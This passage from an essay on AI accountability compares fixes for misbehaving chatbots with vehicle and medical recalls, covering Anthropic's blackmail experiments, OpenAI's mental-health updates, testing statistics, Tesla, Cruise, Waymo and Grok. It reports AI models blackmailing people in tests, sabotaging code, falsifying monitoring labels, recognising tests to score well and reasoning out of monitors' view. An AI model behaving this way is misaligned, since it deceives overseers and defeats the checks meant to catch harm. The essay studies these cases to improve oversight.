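The last two rows look equally good on this test. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more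 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model was given tools and a dramatic plot, it fell back on what it had absorbed earlier from the internet, including science fiction about rogue machines. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this account, training on thousands of blackmail plots teaches a model how to behave in blackmail plots, while training on advice about many different problems, with the reasons explained, gives it something to apply elsewhere. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal, and when the researchers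 skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. The benefits of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, an encouraging sign that later training won't necessarily undo a fix. But that round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it was an easier test than training the model to win coding contests would have been.

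The experiments also show that patching a model by training it on cases like those in a test can raise its score without improving its behavior much elsewhere, so the test stops detecting the wider problem. If a company trains its model on a conversation reported in the newspapers and then announces that the model handles that conversation perfectly, the public learns almost nothing about whether the wider problem is fixed. Kutasov and colleagues do think such training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting around the safeguards.

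Seven months later, another researcher at the company was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates Claude's misbehaviour, at a company with an interest in its training working. It is compatible with the earlier paper, which showed that some training can carry over to new situations but did not claim that most of it does.

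Recent events support Lindsey's view. Anthropic blamed the break-ins during its security tests on two kinds of misalignment that it had already described in reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies from July in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. This does not mean that the blackmail came back, but similar misconduct continued after it stopped.

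### The best evidence that fixes work

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, rating responses or giving advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measurements for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

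- In real use, responses that fell short of the company's standards became an estimated 65 percent less common.
- On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91 percent of the new model's responses met the standards, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5.
- Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o.

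The three measurements have different weaknesses, but their results point in the same direction. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was no longer the default. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The estimate from real use depends on software that finds the relevant conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds scores for a wider set of tests.

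| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers when users express an intention to harm themselves | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Acceptable answers when users ask how to harm themselves | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Acceptable answers to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers to signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers to short factual questions | 46% | 44% |
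| Invented answers to short factual questions | 49% | 52% |

The huge improvements in the middle rows are probably somewhat exaggerated, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail one conversation in ten, at random. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score zero and the second 90 percent, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it, so these tests would miss any danger that the guides left out. The last two rows suggest a small drop in factual accuracy, though some of that may be chance.

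OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, was released less than six weeks after the update and mostly kept the gains. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the faster version did slightly worse than the October model on the difficult tests of mental health and emotional dependence, but still better than the August one. Early measurements in real use showed no clear change for self-harm. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavorable comparison with its own earlier model.

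In May 2026 OpenAI described a further fix for danger that builds up gradually. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent in long conversations and by 39 percent across several conversations. These figures are much less useful than the earlier ones because they come without a starting rate. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 safe responses in every 100, or from 20 to 30. The tests also used simulated dangerous conversations.

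In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI says the model answered difficult requests drawn from real use more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. The drop in refusals matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Outside assessments have been less favorable. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI had published its own tests of responses to under-18s the day before, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The group's verdict shows why a company's tests shouldn't be the only ones, though a verdict on a product for teenagers doesn't show that the October 2025 fix stopped working.

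Research on other failures gives more reason for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and revised it based on its scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well.

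Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) announced that these fixes did not degrade the models' other capabilities, but the study itself says only that they "largely" preserved them. A bigger limitation is that the study's title refers to well-characterised failures, which are those somebody has already learned to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering update in April 2025.

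### How many trials it takes

Most of these tests count failures on hard cases, where failures are common. It is much more difficult to show that a rare failure has become rarer still. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to make that chance 5 percent or less:

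(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the number needed rises by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
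|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A perfect score on 1,000 representative conversations would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Lower rates can still produce many failures in a widely used product. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. If each had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,600 dangerous answers a week, and even 1 in 10,000 would mean 120.

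Comparing two versions takes even more trials. A company would need around 470,000 relevant conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting that a fix had halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This helps explain why OpenAI warned that its early measurements of GPT-5.1 in real use had wide error bars.

Engineers can verify some fixes without statistics. Google's engineers can confirm that their app never shows the word "gorilla" by reading the code that blocks it. The crudest fixes are often the easiest to verify, which may be part of their appeal to a company after a scandal.

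### Why representative trials are scarce

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. The simplest way to get such trials is to sample real conversations, but OpenAI estimated that only 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Finding 30,000 such messages by random sampling would mean searching about 60 million, nearly all of them private and irrelevant.

Companies therefore use software to find the relevant conversations, but the software makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Missed cases are a bigger worry, because the software probably misses people who only hint at their distress, and a chatbot is likely to misread the same people. A sample without them would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

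Invented test conversations are easier to produce, but 30,000 rewordings of 50 scripts are closer to 50 independent trials than to 30,000. Invented conversations may also lack what made the original dangerous. Adam Raine's parents describe months of exchanges with ChatGPT, which few testers would reproduce even once.

Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses a Claude Sonnet model that scored zero on a measure of misaligned behaviour because it recognised the test. Even thirty thousand trials of that kind without a failure would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on models gaming their evaluations and on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating real work, which suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously. Reading a model's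 written reasoning used to be a good way to detect when it recognised a test, but Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Somebody also has to grade the answers. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, the test needs 37,500 trials instead of 30,000. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the good answers, people have to check about 300 false alarms for every 30,000 trials. The company may also replace the model before the testing is finished, and the new model would then have to be tested separately.

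The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to avoid sampling altogether. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to use the structure a model acquires in training to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without needing to observe a failure. This is still research, and no company can use it yet to check a patch.

### What a company would have to publish

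Outsiders can't judge a fix from an announcement that a model is now "50 percent safer". They would need the company to publish:

- what failed, what probably caused it, and which part of the system changed in which version;
- the number of trials and failures before and after the fix, with a margin of error;
- how the company chose the test cases, and whether it had trained the model on them or on similar ones;
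- results from a test that the people who made the fix had not seen, along with any loss of other abilities;
- an estimate of the failure rate in real use, with an explanation of how the company found the relevant conversations and how many it probably missed;
- the same results for each later model.

OpenAI's publications in October and November 2025 cover much of this list. OpenAI compared two versions on the same tests, acknowledged that the cases were unusually hard, disclosed small losses and tracked the results in the next model. It didn't report the number of failures in real use or the margin of error, and outsiders could not repeat the tests.

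A public test helps with the last problem. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that anyone can use to compare models. But developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so an independent body should keep a second test private. That body would need access to both the faulty and corrected versions of the model, and permission to examine a sample of real conversations in confidence.

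None of this requires a company to prove that a failure will never happen again, which no number of trials could do. If it has run 3,000 representative trials without a failure, it can report that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 and let others look for failures that the trials missed.

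## What recalls and withdrawals add to a fix

Chatbot makers can mostly choose whether to publish such figures, but an American carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, and fix it under public rules. The rules also cover software, and the remedy may be an update that the company would have sent out anyway. In February 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". If he is right, a software recall adds only paperwork to a patch, so its value as accountability depends on what that paperwork allows other people to do.

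### The steps of a vehicle recall

1. Someone finds a defect. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, either the maker or the agency can decide that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum standard. Makers start most recalls before NHTSA gets involved, as the legal information site LegalFix notes. Otherwise NHTSA may investigate, first in a preliminary evaluation and then in a longer engineering analysis. It can order a recall if the maker refuses to start one.
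2. The maker reports to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that there is a defect. It says how many vehicles the recall covers, what is wrong, how it found out and what it will do. NHTSA publishes the report.
3. The maker writes to owners, normally within 60 days. An archived official guide, *What does it mean when a manufacturer initiates a safety recall*, explains that the letter must describe the defect, the danger and the free remedy.
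4. The maker repairs or replaces the product, refunds the owner or, in rare cases, buys the vehicle back. It chooses the remedy at first, but may have to change it if it doesn't work.
5. The maker reports every quarter how many vehicles it has remedied.
6. If NHTSA doubts the remedy, it can open a further inquiry called a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

NHTSA can also demand documents and answers. In a December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, it warned the driverless taxi company Waymo that failing to respond could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA is much closer to what Bovens means by a forum than anything OpenAI faced in April 2025.

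### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Yet the drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention, so NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak.

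On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. It conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says it accepted the remedy "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA published its own analysis the following April, so the public could read the regulator's reasons as well as the company's.

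Tesla sent the remedy to the cars over the internet. It enlarged some warnings, tightened the checks on drivers and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed them. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that about 90 percent of the cars had the remedy by the spring of 2024, and Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 98.8 percent by January 2026. Recalls that require a trip to a garage usually reach a much smaller share of owners. But these reports only count the cars that received the update and don't measure whether it made anyone drive more safely.

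NHTSA soon had doubts about that. In April 2024 it opened a recall query, and NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. They fell into the same three categories that the agency had identified before the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out further concerns:

- With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
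- Existing owners had to switch on one part of the remedy themselves, and could switch it off again, even while driving.
- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra checks that follow when a driver turns Autopilot on.

Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because it may have prevented many others. NHTSA sensibly asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also asked about two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall, one to reduce skidding crashes and one for collisions in turn lanes. The agency had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and it asked why Tesla hadn't declared the updates as remedies. No regulator has the power to ask a chatbot company that question about every unannounced patch.

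The query also shows the procedure's main weakness, which is that it is slow. More than two years later, NHTSA seems to have published no conclusion. Its investigations sometimes end in the company's favour. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after more than four years, the agency closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard.

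### What Cruise left out

A regulator can judge a remedy only if it knows what went wrong, and it often depends on the maker for that information. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

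Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first reports to NHTSA left it out. In meetings with officials, employees tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, though it did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

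In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. The fix may well have been sound. Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the calculation for rare failures, cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out even the higher of those rates. That was too long to wait, so NHTSA had to rely on simulations and on what Cruise told it about the fault.

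In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision for at least two years. That November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Both penalties were for concealing information, not for injuring the pedestrian, who reportedly received $8 million to $12 million in a private settlement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so the corrected software had little future use.

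### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall of its self-driving software shows most clearly what the procedure adds, because the company had finished changing the software before it declared the recall. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses. After a software release in August 2025, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the way, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the cause in October. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that every affected car received a correction between 5 and 17 November.

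The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by then or soon after. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district complained that five had happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply and whether it had a fix, and then asked, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?" According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent updates were enough.

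The recall itself changed nothing in any car, but it put on record that 3,067 vehicles had the defect, what had caused it and the date by which Waymo said it had corrected them all. Waymo told NHTSA that it had no owners to notify because it owned every car, although the people most at risk were children crossing the road. Recall law assumes that the maker has sold the product. AI developers run many of their models on computers they control, so a rule copied from car recalls might leave them with nobody to notify either.

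On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. There was no crash, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In its recall report, Waymo had blamed a software rule about blocking other vehicles and had not mentioned remote workers. NHTSA had asked Waymo more relevant questions forty days before the incident, about what part remote workers played around school buses and how the company designed the screens they used.

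In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Without a declared completion date, nobody outside the company could have told which incidents came after the fix. But the public still can't calculate how often the cars fail, because NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March", which is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a ticket.

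Waymo handled two other faults more cautiously in 2026. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads and into closed construction zones on freeways. Letters from NHTSA show that in both cases the company declared a recall before it had a final remedy. In the meantime, it added weather limits on where its cars could drive and, for the construction-zone fault, restricted freeway driving. Both measures partly withdrew the service, which is roughly what the Austin schools had requested but not received.

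### Corrective action in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" more narrowly than most people do. Under Article 3, a recall is a measure to get an AI system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. These definitions have applied since February 2025.

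Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to think that it breaches the Act. The provider must also tell the system's distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 79, the authorities can order corrective action and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

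Like the duty to report incidents, Article 20 has been postponed along with the rules on high-risk systems, and it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It doesn't cover most chatbots. Article 93 separately allows the European Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over such models since August 2026.

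Article 20 legally requires the provider to correct the system, but it lets the provider decide first whether retraining is enough or the system must be withdrawn or recalled. It also does not require anyone to notify the people on whom the system was used. If a hiring program wrongly rejects applicants, its provider would have to tell the employer but not the applicants.

### Recalls of medical AI

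The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "recall" broadly, so a hospital may keep a recalled device and install corrected software. Researchers can use the FDA's public records to study failures across a whole industry, which nobody can yet do for chatbots.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's decision. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no evidence from tests on patients or their data.

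This is partly because most makers have to show only that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which seldom requires a clinical trial. Recalls may therefore catch faults that better testing would have found before any patient was involved. However, Lee and colleagues could show only an association. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. They may release products too early, or they may have more customers to notice faults. A device with no recalls could be safe, little used or badly monitored.

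American law also lets a maker get advance approval for planned changes to a device, including retraining, if it explains how it will test them. Outside regulators can therefore stop a bad fix before it is made.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has sometimes gone beyond correction and made companies destroy their models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. The company had to delete the misused pictures and the models built with them. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". This was closer to confiscation than to a fix, because the FTC did not need to show that the models worked badly.

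In 2023, the FTC alleged that facial recognition used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models developed from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to tell customers when it added them to the database.

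Floridi and Sanders saw deletion as a way to hold the software itself accountable. In these cases, deletion penalises the company, which loses something it paid to build. But neither settlement gave money to the people whose photographs or faces the companies had used. As with retraining, someone should keep a sealed copy of the old model for as long as those people might sue.

### What each position would credit

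The table compares the usual form of each response. A company can always do more than the minimum.

| | Silent model update | Voluntary withdrawal | Legal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding of a defect | None | Only if the maker chooses to explain | A published report, though the maker may dispute the regulator's reasons |
| Notice to those affected | None | Users see that the product has gone, but people it harmed earlier may hear nothing | Owners or organisations using the product, but seldom bystanders or patients |
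| Outside check | Only if outsiders happen to test the system | Anyone can see that the product has gone, but nobody has to approve its return | A regulator can demand data and reopen the case |
| Compensation | None | Perhaps a refund | A free remedy for owners, but nothing for injuries |

People who care mainly about preventing harm should value the outside check most, because they most need to know whether a remedy works, and NHTSA's doubts about Tesla and Waymo concerned exactly that. Filing reports need not delay a repair, since Waymo corrected its cars first and filed afterwards. A more serious worry is that companies will escape the procedure by not calling an update a remedy, as NHTSA seems to have suspected Tesla of doing with its two extra updates.

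A recall report describes a defective product and contains little about the organisation that made it, so under the structural position it would count only partly as accountability. Waymo's school bus recall report covered a software rule, while the failure in January involved a remote worker and the question on the worker's screen. The supervision that Cruise accepted was more promising because it applied to the company as well as to its cars. NHTSA also asked Tesla how it had decided on the recall and what evidence supported each part of the remedy. Such questions can expose bad decision-making, although much of what companies answer stays confidential.

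Restorative theorists think victims should come before owners, but a recall deals with owners first and sometimes with no one else. The Austin school district could ask Waymo to stop driving at certain hours, but could not make it stop when it refused. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the district a larger role by making it a formal party to the board's investigation, alongside Waymo. People who speak for the children can therefore help establish what happened, though not decide what Waymo owes anyone.

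Defenders of the fault-based position would give the recall itself the least credit. Tesla recalled two million cars while rejecting the regulator's analysis, and the relatives of people killed while Autopilot was in use still had to sue. Cruise paid penalties, but for hiding the facts. If it had told NHTSA about the dragging on the first day and issued the same recall, it would probably have paid neither federal penalty, even though the pedestrian's injuries would have been just as bad.

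## How a record of fixes can hide the harm done before them

A product recall leaves a public record of the repair, and a careful chatbot company publishes a similar record of its fixes. Such a record can be accurate without including how many people the faulty product hurt or what happened to them.

### Counting from the day of the fix

Imagine a chatbot with 10 million daily users that seriously harms one in a million of them each day. That is ten people a day, and for simplicity, no one is harmed twice. The company takes 45 days to notice the problem and another 15 to fix it, so the chatbot harms 600 people before the fix. The fix reduces the harm by 90 percent, to one person a day.

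The company can now truthfully announce that serious harm has fallen by 90 percent. That figure compares two daily rates, so it would be the same whether the fault had lasted a week or a year, and whether the company had compensated all 600 people or none of them.

The table shows how the first year would change if the company did better in different ways.

| | Harmed before the fix | Harmed in the rest of the year |
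|---|---|---|
| The original example | 600 | 305 |
| The fix removes 99 percent of the harm | 600 | About 30 |
| Engineers need 5 days for the fix, not 15 | 500 | 315 |
| The company notices after 10 days, not 45 | 250 | 340 |

The fix is well worth having, because the chatbot would otherwise have harmed 3,650 people in the year instead of 905. But about two thirds of the 905 were harmed before the fix, and noticing the problem sooner would have spared more people than anything else in the table. Readers can't tell from an announcement of a 90 percent improvement how long the company took to notice the problem.

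OpenAI's figures from October 2025 have this gap. The company estimated that an update had made unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm 65 percent less common, which would mean they had been nearly three times as common before it. A larger improvement implies a worse earlier version. OpenAI did not estimate how many people had received the earlier responses, though it could have done so roughly by multiplying the old failure rate by the number of such conversations.

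### Losing the version that did the harm

To get anything from the company, one of the 600 would have to show what the chatbot did. Someone who falls off a faulty ladder can keep the ladder as evidence, but a chatbot user has at most a transcript, and after the fix the same question may get a good answer.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes a related problem he calls update opacity, in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. If a diagnostic program rates a scan as harmless in March and suspicious in April, the doctor can't tell whether the program has become better or worse at reading such scans. The usual methods of explaining an AI system's output don't help much, because they explain what one version did and not why two versions differ.

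Hatherley considers three remedies. A "bi-factual" explanation would show the doctor why the old version gave one answer and the new version another. Dynamic model reporting would update the system's documentation as the system changes. Update compatibility would restrict updates to those that preserve the behaviour users rely on. He thinks each has risks or serious limitations. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the idea further and treats it as a problem for governance as well as for users.

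Hatherley focuses mainly on people who use AI to make decisions, but update opacity could be worse for a patient whose tumour the March version missed. The patient needs to know what that version did with her scan, and the maker may no longer have a working copy. If she complains in May, the maker can correctly reply that its program detects tumours like hers.

Logs of what a system did can partly make up for a missing version, but the company usually holds them. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The car sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When her family and her injured boyfriend sued, Tesla told them it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip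 in the car, and that Tesla later acknowledged it had been on its servers all along. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In August 2025 a jury found the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

Those plaintiffs had the car and could hire an expert to examine it. People harmed by a chatbot have no equivalent of the chip. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but other families have had more trouble getting chat records. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had declined to provide the full history of his chats.

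### Grok's separate failures

A company can also avoid judgement by treating each failure as a new event with its own cause. The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). Grok replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X, so millions of people can see its failures.

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | xAI's response |
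|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee had changed its instructions without asking | Removed the instruction |
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions | Published the instructions, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring |
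| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update, live for 16 hours, had led it to echo extremist posts by users | Removed the faulty code and apologised |
| January 2026 | Made sexualised images of real people | Users had broken the rules | Restricted image editing, in stages |

Each explanation may be accurate, but the first three failures together suggest that xAI had no reliable way of checking changes to Grok's instructions. In May 2025 it promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review, and less than two months later another harmful set of instructions reached the public. Someone who looked only at July would see that xAI found the bad instructions quickly, apologised and explained itself in reasonable detail. Nobody with the power to compel an answer seems to have asked xAI about the failures as a series.

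The January failure had a different immediate cause, but the same neglect may have been the underlying cause. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

A series of failures and fixes can look like steady progress. If the company in the invented example had five such failures in a year, it would harm 3,000 people before the fixes, yet it could truthfully announce a 90 percent improvement five times.

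### The sexualised images of January 2026

In December 2025 xAI let all Grok users create and edit images. People on X began replying to photographs of women with requests to undress them, and Grok posted the altered pictures underneath. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

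The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports a larger estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It covers images of men and children as well as women, including 23,000 of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 images and, with help from AI software, classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok had made in those 11 days.

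The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the overall figure. But the figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it roughly a fifth too high or too low. Misclassified images could cause larger errors. According to Computer Weekly, a separate study by AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images it examined. The two studies used different categories and dates, but both show that such images made up a large part of Grok's output.

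None of these estimates gives the number of people in the pictures. One woman might appear in dozens of images, and some images may show nobody real. Anyone trying to compensate the people depicted would need to identify them, and a total number of images is little help in doing so.

X announced on 9 January that only paying users could edit images, but The Star reported that others still could. Virginia claims in a lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, called this "a welcome development" but continued to investigate what had gone wrong. Virginia alleges that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and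 website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts that Reuters also found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said that the people in them had not consented.

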